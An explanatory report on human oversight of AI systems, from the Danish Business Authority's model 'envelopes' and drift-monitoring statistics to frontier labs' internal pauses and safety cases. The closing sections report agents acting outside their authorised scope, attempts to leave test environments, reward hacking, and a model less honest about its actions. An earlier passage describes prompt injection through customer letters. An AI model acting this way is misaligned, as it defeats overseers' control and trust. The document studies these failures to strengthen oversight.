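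Training data needed more continuous work. In one project the lab had about 6,000 documents with labels, kept some of them for testing, and asked specialists whether these gave an accurate picture. The agency also refused to use models that keep learning from new cases by themselves. A model stayed as it was until the lab retrained it, which made its behaviour easier to predict but allowed it to become outdated. One caseworker recalled a year in which many bakeries had committed fraud. The same firms had since moved into flowers or computers, so a search for more bakeries would have missed them. Data scientists and caseworkers therefore had to meet regularly to decide when a model needed new examples. (The agency later developed this into a fuller routine, which Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller (2025), in *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems*, describe.)

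The input envelope mattered most for identity documents. People photographed their passports in poor light and at odd angles, and the imported program the lab used to read the text performed badly. The data scientists improved its results by rotating the pictures first.

Signature gave caseworkers probabilities instead of a final decision. If a founder phoned to ask why the agency had rejected her application, the caseworker could say, without knowing anything about the neural network, that he had looked at the document and found no signature.

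This output envelope may have let some errors through. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) reports that caseworkers checked the documents that the model classified as incomplete or with low confidence, while the others went on to the next step. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications lack a signature, and the model flags 90 of these and 10 complete ones. However carefully caseworkers check the 100 flagged applications, they will miss the 10 unsigned ones among the other 900, and those errors will remain unless somebody notices them later. Checking a random 100 of the 900 would give about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one.

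The researchers found no discussion of function envelopes, which rule out certain uses of a model even if it would be accurate. They suggest the law had already fixed each model's purpose. But the lab's chief data scientist worried about "going outside our initial intentions" as the agency used more data connected with people's incomes, which sounds much like a concern about function. The bankruptcy model also left the agency's control, since outside advisers used it and the agency took no responsibility for the results. One adviser said organisations received it only with training and documentation. Usually no law defines what a company's models are for, so a team like the insurer's has to state each model's purpose itself and restrict access to the scores.

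### When did the agency insist on an explanation?

A person can follow a short decision tree from the data to the answer. A deep neural network may predict more accurately, but it can have millions of parameters, and nobody can trace its answer in the same way. An organisation that needs explanations may therefore have to accept a less accurate model. Envelopes can limit the harm from a neural network's mistakes enough to make it acceptable, even though it remains just as hard to explain.

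The agency used a neural network for Signature because a caseworker can check for a signature at a glance. Fraud is harder to spot, so for new companies the lab wanted a model that could show the caseworker which facts had led it to flag a company. The lab chose gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and rejected a deep neural network as too complex to explain.

"Explainable" is a relative term here, since Asatiani and colleagues named gradient boosting in 2021 as a technique that makes a decision tree far harder to explain. Gradient boosting can still rank the factors that mattered most, which tells a caseworker where to start looking. The agency may not have lost much accuracy by choosing more explainable models. The chief data scientist said gradient boosting had come first when the lab compared several models, and the researchers describe the losses from choosing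 transparent models as negligible in most cases. Neither article gives accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how much the agency gained from its unexplainable models.

Nagbøl and Müller (2020), who developed the agency's procedures for evaluating models, explain the choice in *X-RAI*. The agency's models supported decisions without making them, and users need less explanation if they can immediately check whether an output is true.

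Suppose a simple model is wrong in 8 per cent of cases and a neural network in 4 per cent. When a caseworker checks every document for a signature, she might catch 95 per cent of either model's errors, which leaves 0.4 per cent of cases wrong with the simple model and 0.2 per cent with the network. When she checks for fraud, the simple model's reasons might help her catch 70 per cent of its errors, while she catches only 30 per cent of the network's. The simple model then does better, with 2.4 per cent of cases still wrong compared with 2.8 per cent for the network. Explanations don't always help people catch errors, however, so a team should measure how many they catch with each model before it gives up accuracy for an explanation.

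The researchers recommend searching hard for an understandable model before putting an envelope around an opaque one, because several models are often about equally accurate on a problem and one of them may be easy to interpret. In the 2020 article, Asatiani and colleagues accept an opaque model only if its opacity adds very little danger to people, no law requires an explanation, and the organisation can confine its effects internally and have people control its output.

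### How much does one agency prove?

The case shows that an ordinary organisation can put envelopes into practice, but not that the envelopes prevented harm. The researchers did not count wrong decisions, measure how often caseworkers overruled a model, or compare the agency with one that worked differently, and they could not examine long-term effects. Much of the later research also has close ties to the agency. The IT University of Copenhagen lists a follow-up project from 2022 to 2024 to which the agency contributed 956,657 Danish kroner. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but an outside test with planted errors would be more convincing.

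The tasks were also unusually suitable, because most had a narrow question, a standard kind of document and an official who already knew how to answer without the model. According to the 2021 article, a caseworker always verified what a customer-facing model suggested, and the researchers call her the final boundary. She was as prone to fatigue and automation bias as any other reviewer, so this boundary was only as reliable as her checks. Jason also told the researchers that if a company challenged its dissolution in court, the agency would legally need to present only the human's decision. He wanted to be able to explain the model's part too, but another organisation could keep a person in the process for legal protection without ever checking whether that person catches the model's mistakes.

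A small team could copy several of the limits without a lab. In a day or two, the insurer's analyst could have written a check for empty fields and given the handlers a way to mute the scores. She would have had more trouble finding the equivalent of the wooden animal, because people seldom think to test their own model with unexpected inputs. A colleague from another team could spend an afternoon trying to make the model fail.

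### Do envelopes work for language models and agents?

Each of the agency's models had one job, whereas a general language model can summarise a letter, write code and assess a job applicant. Robbins accepted that his five requirements would exclude a general AI, which would do many tasks and accept unlimited inputs. In 2019 he thought no such machine was on the horizon, but today's language models already fit much of the description. Penttinen helped to study envelopes at the agency, and in *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety* he still recommends them because they apply to the whole system around a model. A team using a vendor's model also has to put most of its limits in that surrounding system.

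The team loses most of the training-data envelope. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) points out that the datasets AI companies gather from the web are not public. The team therefore can't inspect them or leave out misleading data, the way the insurer's analyst left out the flood year. It can still choose which of its own documents to give the model. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for judging how mature agents are, recommends keeping the model and its prompts at fixed versions so that behaviour doesn't change unnoticed. This partly replaces the agency's refusal to use continual learning, but only while the vendor still offers the old version.

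Input limits are also weaker for agents built on language models. Signature could give a wrong answer about a bad photograph, but it couldn't take instructions from one. A claims agent could read a sentence in a customer's letter and follow it as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025) explains that applications built on language models do not separate trusted instructions from outside text, and it proposes tags that mark where each piece of text came from. These may help, but the model still has to interpret them correctly. As in the AlphaGo example, it is safer to assume that some harmful inputs will get through and to limit what the system can do in response.

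Output limits carry over well to language models if the answer has a fixed form. *Grounded Inference* (2026) proposes enclosing language models in ordinary software and using them only for steps that it can't do. At the insurer, the model could read a customer's letter and choose one type of damage from a list, and ordinary software could then sort the claim. The model might still choose the wrong type, but it could not promise a payment. Free text is harder to limit. A handler can see at a glance that a signature is missing, but she has to read the policy to check a letter that refuses a claim. According to its supplier in Netcompany's *Paving the way for AI in Danish government*, the Danish agency has since adopted generative AI for writing software tests and similar work. Programmers can check some of that output by running it.

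For agents, boundaries are the most useful envelope, provided that software outside the model enforces them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 16 commercial or other working systems let people restrict an agent's tools, files, networks or similar resources. Instructions in a prompt cannot replace this enforcement. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues that an organisation can enforce a limit only at the point where the agent's decision takes effect.

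Limiting each tool separately may still not be enough. The agency's models passed on narrow results, such as a probability, so a fault in one had few ways to affect the next. An agent can carry whole documents from one tool to another and choose the order of its steps. In the invoice example, copying the rows and sending a file were each allowed, but together they disclosed the data. The insurer would also have to limit combinations of tools, for instance by preventing an agent that reads medical letters from sending messages outside the company. *AgentStripes* also calls for defined limits on any work one agent hands to another.

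The function envelope, which the agency hardly needed, becomes the most difficult one. *Why Generative AI Isn't Formalized (Yet)* (Cohen and Zalmanson, 2025), a study of a large technology company, identifies the openness of generative AI as one of the features that make it hard to formalise. An employee can give a chatbot a new function by typing a new request, without anyone building or approving anything. The insurer could restore a clear function by replacing the chat window with a form that accepts a claim number and returns only a type of damage. But the handlers would lose much of the flexibility that made the tool attractive, and some might go back to a free chatbot for everything else.

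## How is oversight kept working after launch?

A team chooses its limits, thresholds and overseers according to what it knows at launch. Afterwards customers change, vendors upgrade their models and staff leave. Krancher and colleagues start from the risk of drift in their account of the Danish Business Authority's evaluations. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's digital office, CDDO, lists "degrading over time without detection" among the risks of poor testing. To detect a decline, somebody has to keep comparing the system's performance with a record of its past performance.

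### What should the team record before launch?

Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing a system's behaviour against benchmarks, such as performance thresholds set in advance. Without a benchmark, the team can't check a handler's claim that the scores "seem worse lately". In the record for the insurer's triage model, the team could write that version 4 sent 200 of 1,000 test claims to senior handlers, including 70 of the 100 that ended in dispute. The team should also keep the test claims to try later versions on. It should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model, because that decision is harder once twelve people rely on the scores.

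Teams often skip this step. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, followed a project on Brazil's national platform for public consultations, which holds more than 60,000 proposals from citizens. The project was close to bottom-up because the team that maintained the platform suggested using machine learning to sort the proposals by theme, and the government endorsed the idea without including it in the agreed work plan. From 43 project documents and six interviews, the researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria that the system had to meet. The team had formally recorded only 40 per cent of them.

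People judged the Brazilian classifier by technical measures, expert opinion and political assessment, but they had no shared threshold for an acceptable result and never evaluated whether the classifier was useful in practice. The team first let an algorithm find themes in the proposals, then adopted a government vocabulary that managers already used in their reports but that was far from the citizens' own language. This changed the definition of a correct answer, so a proposal's category could become wrong from one month to the next even though its text had not changed. The lead researcher was an engineer on the team, which gave the study unusual access but meant that he was analysing decisions he had helped to make.

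The Danish agency plans its evaluations before launch. According to Nagbøl and Müller, the committee that approves a model sees an evaluation plan with the date of the first meeting, who will attend, where the test cases will come from and the cost of preparing them. The plan also gives the percentage at which the model counts as performing well or badly, the conditions for retraining or muting it, and any busy seasons or forthcoming laws that could affect it. The agency tries to hold the first meeting early because it is hard to predict how a neural network will behave on new data.

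A team also needs to record how its oversight is supposed to work. Manheim and Homewood provide a form with seven fields, to be completed for each method of oversight or control. The retailer might complete it like this for its daily review of refunds:

| Field | Entry for the refund review |
|---|---|
| Oversight or control method | Daily review of a random sample of refund decisions |
| Time-scope and type | After the event; management oversight |
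| Purpose and risks mitigated | Payments to fraudsters; refusals of valid requests |
| Human involvement | A trained reviewer or her deputy reads 60 decisions a day |
| Feasibility conditions | The log includes the customer's evidence; staff can still correct the payment |
| Failure modes | The reviewer gets tired; the evidence is misleading; a rare fault doesn't appear in the sample |
| Review plan | A test with planted errors every month; a full review each year and after any change of use |

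The feasibility conditions are probably the easiest field to neglect. If the retailer starts paying refunds instantly to prepaid cards, staff may still find mistaken refunds in the daily review but no longer be able to recover the money. The refund cap and the stop switch need separate forms because they fail in different ways.

### How can a team detect drift when outcomes arrive late?

The most direct test compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes. But if a disputed claim takes nine months to close, a fault that begins in January may not appear in the outcomes until autumn. T_detect would then be about nine months, which is far too long for most systems.

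The inputs are available at once. One common way to compare them with the test data is to sort them into bands and calculate the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the share of test claims in band i, aᵢ is the share of this month's claims in that band, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares haven't changed. By a convention from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 counts as a small change and a value above 0.25 counts as a large one.

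Suppose half of the test claims were below £1,000, 30 per cent were between £1,000 and £5,000, and 20 per cent were above £5,000. After a wet winter, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The index is about 0.06, which is small by this convention. If the web team's new form raises the share of claims without a repair estimate from 2 to 60 per cent, the index for that field is about 2.5. A large value gives the team a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, because the model may hardly use the field.

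The team can also monitor the outputs. If the model normally sends 20 per cent of claims to senior handlers and the insurer receives 400 claims a week, the weekly share has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. Chance alone will rarely move the share more than three standard deviations, to below 14 or above 26 per cent. With narrower limits, the team would detect faults sooner but get more false alarms. If it tracks 50 measures each week and each has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, it will get two or three false alarms a week and will soon ignore them. With limits at three standard deviations, it would get about one every seven weeks.

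Neither method detects a change in what the inputs mean. *Generic Scorecard Denmark Companies* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example from Creditsafe, which sells credit scores. After the Covid crisis, analysts had to read the accounts of some Danish companies differently, particularly those that had received government support. The same figures could imply different risks in different years, so a program that checked only whether the figures looked normal would have missed the change.

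To find such a change, the team needs at least some outcomes. It can use the earliest ones if it compares claims of the same age. Suppose that a month after 1,000 claims arrive, 600 have closed, and only 2 per cent of those ended in dispute because disputed claims take longer to close. The final share for all 1,000 may be 10 per cent. Comparing the 2 per cent with last year's final share, also 10 per cent, would make disputes seem to have become rarer, but comparing it with last year's figure after one month is fair. The team can also use an early sign of trouble, such as a second complaint within two weeks, in place of the outcome if old records show that it usually preceded a dispute.

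Sometimes the outcome of a decision is never observed. The retailer can find out how well the applicants it hired do their jobs, but not how well the ones its ranking tool rejected would have done. The tool could reject good applicants for years without any sign of it in the staff records. One remedy is to interview a random 5 per cent of the rejected applicants without telling the interviewers which applicants the tool rejected. This requires extra interviews, but it gives the retailer information it can't get by analysing its existing staff.

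A model's influence can also hide its errors. Manheim and Homewood give the example of predictive policing, in which police go where the model predicts crime and record the crime they find there. The records make the prediction look right, while crime elsewhere goes unrecorded. The triage model has a milder version of this problem because senior handlers look harder at the claims it sends them. The insurer could mix a few random claims from the ordinary queue in with those claims and compare what senior handlers find in the two groups.

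### How many decisions should an expert check?

When outcomes are late or missing, an expert can judge a sample of decisions. The sample should be random and include decisions the model made with high confidence. Complaints and odd-looking cases help find faults, but they can't show how common the faults are.

If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n random decisions include at least one wrong one is

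1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding at least one error in n decisions reaches 95 per cent when 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the expert needs to check 299 decisions. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. If the expert checks 300 random decisions and finds none wrong, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than one time in twenty. For a sample of n decisions, the limit is roughly 3/n. Even a rate below this limit can mean many errors. The retailer's model makes 14,400 decisions a day, so an error rate of 0.9 per cent would produce about 130 wrong refunds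 daily.

These figures also assume that the expert recognises every error she sees. If she misses half of them, she has to check 598 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing an error, and finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2 per cent. Checking 598 decisions at two minutes each takes about 20 hours.

Finding one error is much easier than measuring a change in the error rate. If a team finds three errors in 300 decisions, the estimated error rate is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. If the true rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, a sample of 300 would still contain three or fewer errors about 15 per cent of the time. A small team should use samples mainly to notice serious declines in accuracy and shouldn't read much into a difference of one or two errors.

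The team also has to choose when to sample. If it checks 300 decisions every January, a fault that starts in February may go unnoticed for eleven months. If it checks 25 a month, it has a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in a month when 5 per cent of decisions are wrong. Small groups need separate samples. If 2 per cent of claims come from one district, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, too few to show whether the model treats that district badly.

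### Who decides whether to continue, retrain or stop?

At the Danish agency, a caseworker who would otherwise do the model's task checks its classifications and records the results. The people concerned then meet to decide whether the model should continue, be retrained or be shut down. According to Nagbøl and Müller, the form for the meeting covers how many cases were checked, whether those cases were good enough to judge the model by, and whether performance has risen or fallen. It also covers whether the model still meets a business need, so even an accurate model can be taken out of use.

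The form includes the threshold's past values as well as its present one, because small adjustments can hide drift. If the triage model's scores creep upwards, a manager may raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 in March and to 0.8 in June to keep the senior handlers' queue short. Each change looks sensible on its own, but together they suggest that the scores no longer mean what they did at launch.

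Before choosing a remedy, the team needs to find out when the decline began and what else changed then. If wrongly sorted claims doubled in the week the web team released its new form, the best remedy is to restore the repair estimate. Retraining the model on the new claims would only adapt it to work without useful information. To help prevent this, the agency's retraining form requires a suggested root cause. It also covers which old training data remain usable, whether anyone suspects bias against a group, and whether other models depend on this one. If the team can't find the cause quickly and the harm could be serious, it should mute the model while it investigates.

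Correcting the model doesn't help customers it has already harmed. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight after the event is only as good as the organisation's ability to undo or reduce the harm. They give the example of a bank, which can reverse a fraudulent payment if it notices in time. The insurer should therefore go back to the date the fault began, find the affected claims and review them again. Manheim and Homewood also recommend separating errors that the oversight was designed to catch from those nobody anticipated. An unexpected error is a reason to change the oversight as well as the model.

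In the Danish routine, a retrained model goes back to the first questionnaire, which covers its purpose, data and consequences. The agency made these procedures compulsory for every model from its lab. Nagbøl and Müller regard this as a success, though it doesn't show that the procedures reduced errors. When they wrote in 2020, the agency had tried the retraining form only twice. The framework continued to develop during a six-year collaboration with the IT University of Copenhagen. In 2024, Nagbøl and Müller published a version with Oliver Krancher that covers a system's entire life.

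A team can test a new version with little expert work by running it beside the old one without acting on its scores. Suppose both versions of the triage model sort the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 40. An expert needs to judge only those 40, since the two versions are equally right or wrong on the rest. If the new version is right on 28 of them and the old one on 12, luck is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2 per cent of the time. The expert should still check the 12 claims that the new version got wrong, since they could include all the fatal accidents.

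The team may need a new approval when the system's use changes, even if nobody has touched the model. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over after a fault and waits for instructions. This safeguard is reasonable with an adult passenger who will notice that the car has stopped, but it may fail if the company starts using the car to deliver parcels. The team must therefore review the feasibility conditions on its oversight forms, as well as the model's accuracy, for each new use.

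### How should a system change hands or end?

The Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) treats the move from project to daily operation as a transfer of responsibility. Its *Kapittel 8.5 Handover with operational and management plan* advises health services to define who is responsible for the technical, security and clinical sides of an AI system, and to have procedures for recording faults and unexpected performance. The services may also need new roles for human oversight, performance monitoring and data quality.

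A bottom-up project often has no such moment because the builder keeps running the system until she leaves, so her departure has to serve as one. When she resigns or changes department, her manager can look up her systems in the inventory and give her time to hand each one over. A written guide is useful, but a rehearsal better tests whether her successor can take over. Before the triage model's builder moves to pricing, for example, her successor should retrain a copy of the model, change its threshold and switch it off, using only the guide. Every question the successor has to ask reveals a gap in the guide, which the builder can fill before she leaves.

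Some systems should be shut down rather than handed to a new owner. Examples are a model that saves the claims team five hours a week but needs six hours of checking, and a model that affects customers but for which nobody can find a new owner. Before a shutdown, the claims team should check which accounts read the shared table and tell their owners. It could then turn the scores off for a day to find anyone who still relies on them. After the final shutdown, the central team should close the system's accounts and keys, cancel its scheduled jobs and mark it as retired in the inventory. It should keep the last version and the logs for as long as a customer could challenge a decision, because the insurer may need them to explain why a claim took so long.

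### What share of failures does oversight catch?

A team can roughly estimate how much protection these measures give by using Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the retailer's model makes 100 serious mistakes in a month. Reviewers look at 60 of them, recognise 30 as mistakes and repair 24, so the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 per cent of the mistakes repaired. Raising coverage to 0.9 would increase this to 36 per cent. Raising detection to 0.75 instead would have the same effect, and might cost less if the reviewers only need better information on their screens.

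The calculation assumes that one factor can change without affecting the others, but reviewers who cover 50 per cent more cases in the same hours will probably notice fewer errors. If the share of errors they detect falls from a half to a third, the result is 24 per cent, the same as before the increase.

Coverage figures can also be misleading. Coverage in the product should be the share of *failures* that reviewers look at, but most organisations know only the share of *decisions*. The two are about equal if reviewers choose cases at random. If they choose cases with low confidence scores, reviewing 60 per cent of decisions might cover nearly all the failures, or very few if the model is wrong mainly when it is confident.

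The product treats all failures as equally bad, so reviewers can score well if they repair many £20 mistakes but miss one £50,000 fraud. It also ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. Because it is a share, it can improve while the number of unrepaired failures rises. If refund volume doubles while coverage rises to 0.9, the measure improves from 24 to 36 per cent, but unrepaired failures increase from 76 to 128 a month.

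A team also cannot add the results for several safeguards. If one catches 24 per cent of failures and another, working independently, catches 36 per cent, together they catch about 51 per cent. If they tend to catch the same failures, the total could be as low as 36 per cent. Manheim and Homewood describe metrics for oversight as rudimentary, and this metric is most useful for showing which part of the process is weakest. Detection is the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed.

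### How can an organisation test its overseers?

A tester can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in their queue. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. The retailer has to make sure a planted decision never reaches a customer, for instance by marking it in a part of the database that the reviewer can't see and blocking the payment.

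A small test gives only a rough result. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured detection rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50 and 70 per cent. A team can plant a few errors each month and combine the results, as long as the reviewing process stays the same.

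The planted errors should resemble real ones, so past incidents are a good source. They should also be rare, because attention fades when nearly every case is correct, and planting errors in one case in ten will keep reviewers more alert than they are on an ordinary day. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors but not when. If a missed error leads to a reprimand, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, so the tester also needs to count the correct decisions they reject.

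Records of overrides provide a second estimate. For each override, the log should show the system's output, the overseer's decision, her reason and, eventually, whether the output or the decision proved correct. The number of overrides means little on its own, because an overseer who never overrides the system may be seeing only correct outputs or may have stopped reading them. The organisation also has to check a random sample of the outputs she accepted.

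Suppose a reviewer overrides 10 of 1,000 decisions and is right about eight of them. An expert then checks a random sample of the 990 she accepted and finds that 2 per cent are wrong, which implies that she missed about 20 errors. She therefore caught eight of about 28 errors, or 29 per cent. If she caught 60 per cent of the planted errors, they were probably too easy, and the retailer should use the lower figure until it has better planted errors.

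Stop drills test whether people can act once they know about a fault. The organiser announces an imaginary fault and times how long the staff take to decide, stop the system and start the manual process. The retailer expects this to take 30 minutes. If the night shift needs 70 minutes because only the day manager has the password, the refund model could make 700 more decisions before it stops.

The drill should last long enough to test the manual process too. If 600 refund requests arrive each hour and 12 employees can each handle ten, the queue grows by 480 an hour. The retailer then has to decide whether to bring in more staff, delay the less urgent refunds or let a simple rule approve the smallest. It is better to discover the shortfall in a drill agreed in advance for a quiet day than during a real fault. If a mistake could harm customers, the first drill should use a copy of the system.

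### What can automated checks take over?

People can't do all this by hand for every project. If a daily check takes ten minutes, checking 120 projects would take 20 hours a day. Software can do much of the routine work, such as comparing inputs with the test data, running saved test cases after each vendor upgrade, and checking that a system's permissions match the inventory. It can also alert the central team when an owner's staff account closes or a system's logs stop arriving. If each project produces one false alarm every 100 days, the central team would review about one a day.

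Manheim and Homewood classify this kind of monitoring as passive oversight because people get involved only after an alert. It works for faults that somebody has described precisely enough to program. People still have to judge everything else and test the monitoring program itself. If its data feed fails, the program may report no problems, so the central team should send it a known fault every week and check that the alarm goes off.

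A team might also have a second language model check the work of the first. How much this helps depends on the share of the first model's errors that the checker misses. If an agent makes mistakes in 2 per cent of its letters and the checker misses a fifth of them, 0.4 per cent of the letters will still contain mistakes. If the checker uses the same underlying model as the agent and misses four fifths, the figure will be 1.6 per cent. The team should test the checker on a collection of the agent's own past mistakes, because the errors in a general test of error detection may be unlike the ones this agent makes.

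Manheim and Homewood note that further human review can correct a slip, but not an error that the reviewer lacks the understanding to recognise. The same applies to software. Suppose the insurer's agent reads £5,000 on a smudged repair bill as £500. A second copy of the model, given the same scan, will probably make the same mistake, and five copies may agree on it. A simple program with no language ability could catch the error because it compares the amount with a different source, the repair firm's electronic invoice.

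## What have AI laboratories done about their own internal projects?

The companies that develop the most capable models need such checks on a much larger scale, because their own staff use the models as agents before anyone outside does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. It also reported that in August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work.

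Outsiders have little evidence beyond what AI companies report about their own projects. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

Watching so many agents takes a lot of work even if they behave well. If 30,000 agents ran all day and each raised one false alarm every 100 days, staff would have to examine about 300 alarms a day, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

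### How much of the work starts from below?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rule on who may launch a training run, an evaluation or an internal agent. The best evidence on how projects start concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. An environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions "environment owners", who build environments and must test and fix them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its review system could vet them.

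A large training run therefore seems to be a central project that uses many parts built by smaller teams. Those teams may have been following a central plan, so this is only weak evidence of bottom-up research. Employees' use of agents looks more like the insurer's case. In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard, which suggests employees could still do so at the time.

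A fault in one small part can affect everyone who later uses the model. If a scoring program has a gap, the model may learn to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with such gaps. In simulations, this model was more willing to take harmful actions to complete a task than the company's public models. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it doesn't show how much damage a few of them would do in a normal mix. In February, Anthropic had noticed signs of reward hacking in a real training run and gone back to a version of the model it had saved three days earlier.

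### What did the companies pause?

Agents at several laboratories acted outside their authorised scope in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work that year, and Anthropic's first pause came in April, before the summer's incidents. The table combines Anthropic's account with two from OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The length of the September pause comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

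| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What happened before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in production training | About a month | Owners tested and fixed their environments; every fixed one needed a new certificate |
| OpenAI, reported in July | Staff access to a model trained for very long tasks | Not stated | New tests based on the failures; monitoring of whole sessions; more control for users |
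| OpenAI, reported in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation of research systems; wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, reported in August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A program that detects attempts to leave the test environment; manual review of some environments |
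| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Further safety and security work |

Anthropic also paused cybersecurity tests that outside partners ran on its unreleased models. It resumed them once the partners had adopted practices such as verifying before each test that the system is isolated and telling the model exactly what is out of bounds. The partners should also confirm that the task can be solved within the rules, because an agent without a permitted solution often looks for a forbidden one.

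During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Until it has tested the reviewers on environments it knows to be flawed, a certificate shows only that someone approved the environment.

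Before restoring staff access to its long-task model, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and the model may behave differently in a replay. The monitor can pause a session, but the decision to continue then falls to the employee using the agent, who knows the task better than anyone but also wants it finished.

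Testing before release didn't prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its audits had given no warning of such severe problems. It has since added tests for such problems, including a task with no permitted solution.

The companies say much less about who made these decisions. OpenAI's July and August accounts use "we" throughout and name no decision-maker. Anthropic is a little more specific about an effort that began in early April, in which its security team directed work across the company and could override other work, including research. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic told Axios that it had needed the later pauses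 in some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems.

### Who may approve a training run?

OpenAI's formal procedure, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group can therefore advise against a project but can't stop it.

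OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a stricter standard, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For a training run, the argument might be that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that somebody would stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the result of an attempt to break the isolation. OpenAI calls safety cases of this standard an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

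According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give them control and accountability, as Grote and colleagues recommend. Staff should also be able to trace where else a misaligned model, one that doesn't act as its developers intended, has been used, for instance to produce training data for another model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that the company recommends storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to an employee who uses a finished model as an agent.

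Several vetoes provide less protection if everyone relies on the same document. If three managers each have an independent 40 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous run, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. Now suppose all three rely on a safety case that omits the danger half the time, and each stops 80 per cent of the runs whose danger it mentions. Each manager still stops 40 per cent of dangerous runs, but together they stop only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 50 per cent. A fourth manager reading the same safety case would hardly help, but a reviewer with her own access to the training records might.

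OpenAI says some of this was in force by November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before release. For its Astra model, OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model acts as intended, before wider internal use. But its decisions only "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The individual vetoes come from guidelines that OpenAI was still putting into practice in September, and it has not shown publicly that a manager has used one.

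OpenAI scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was normal business because users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore a weaker test of OpenAI's safety process than stopping a model that would have sold well.

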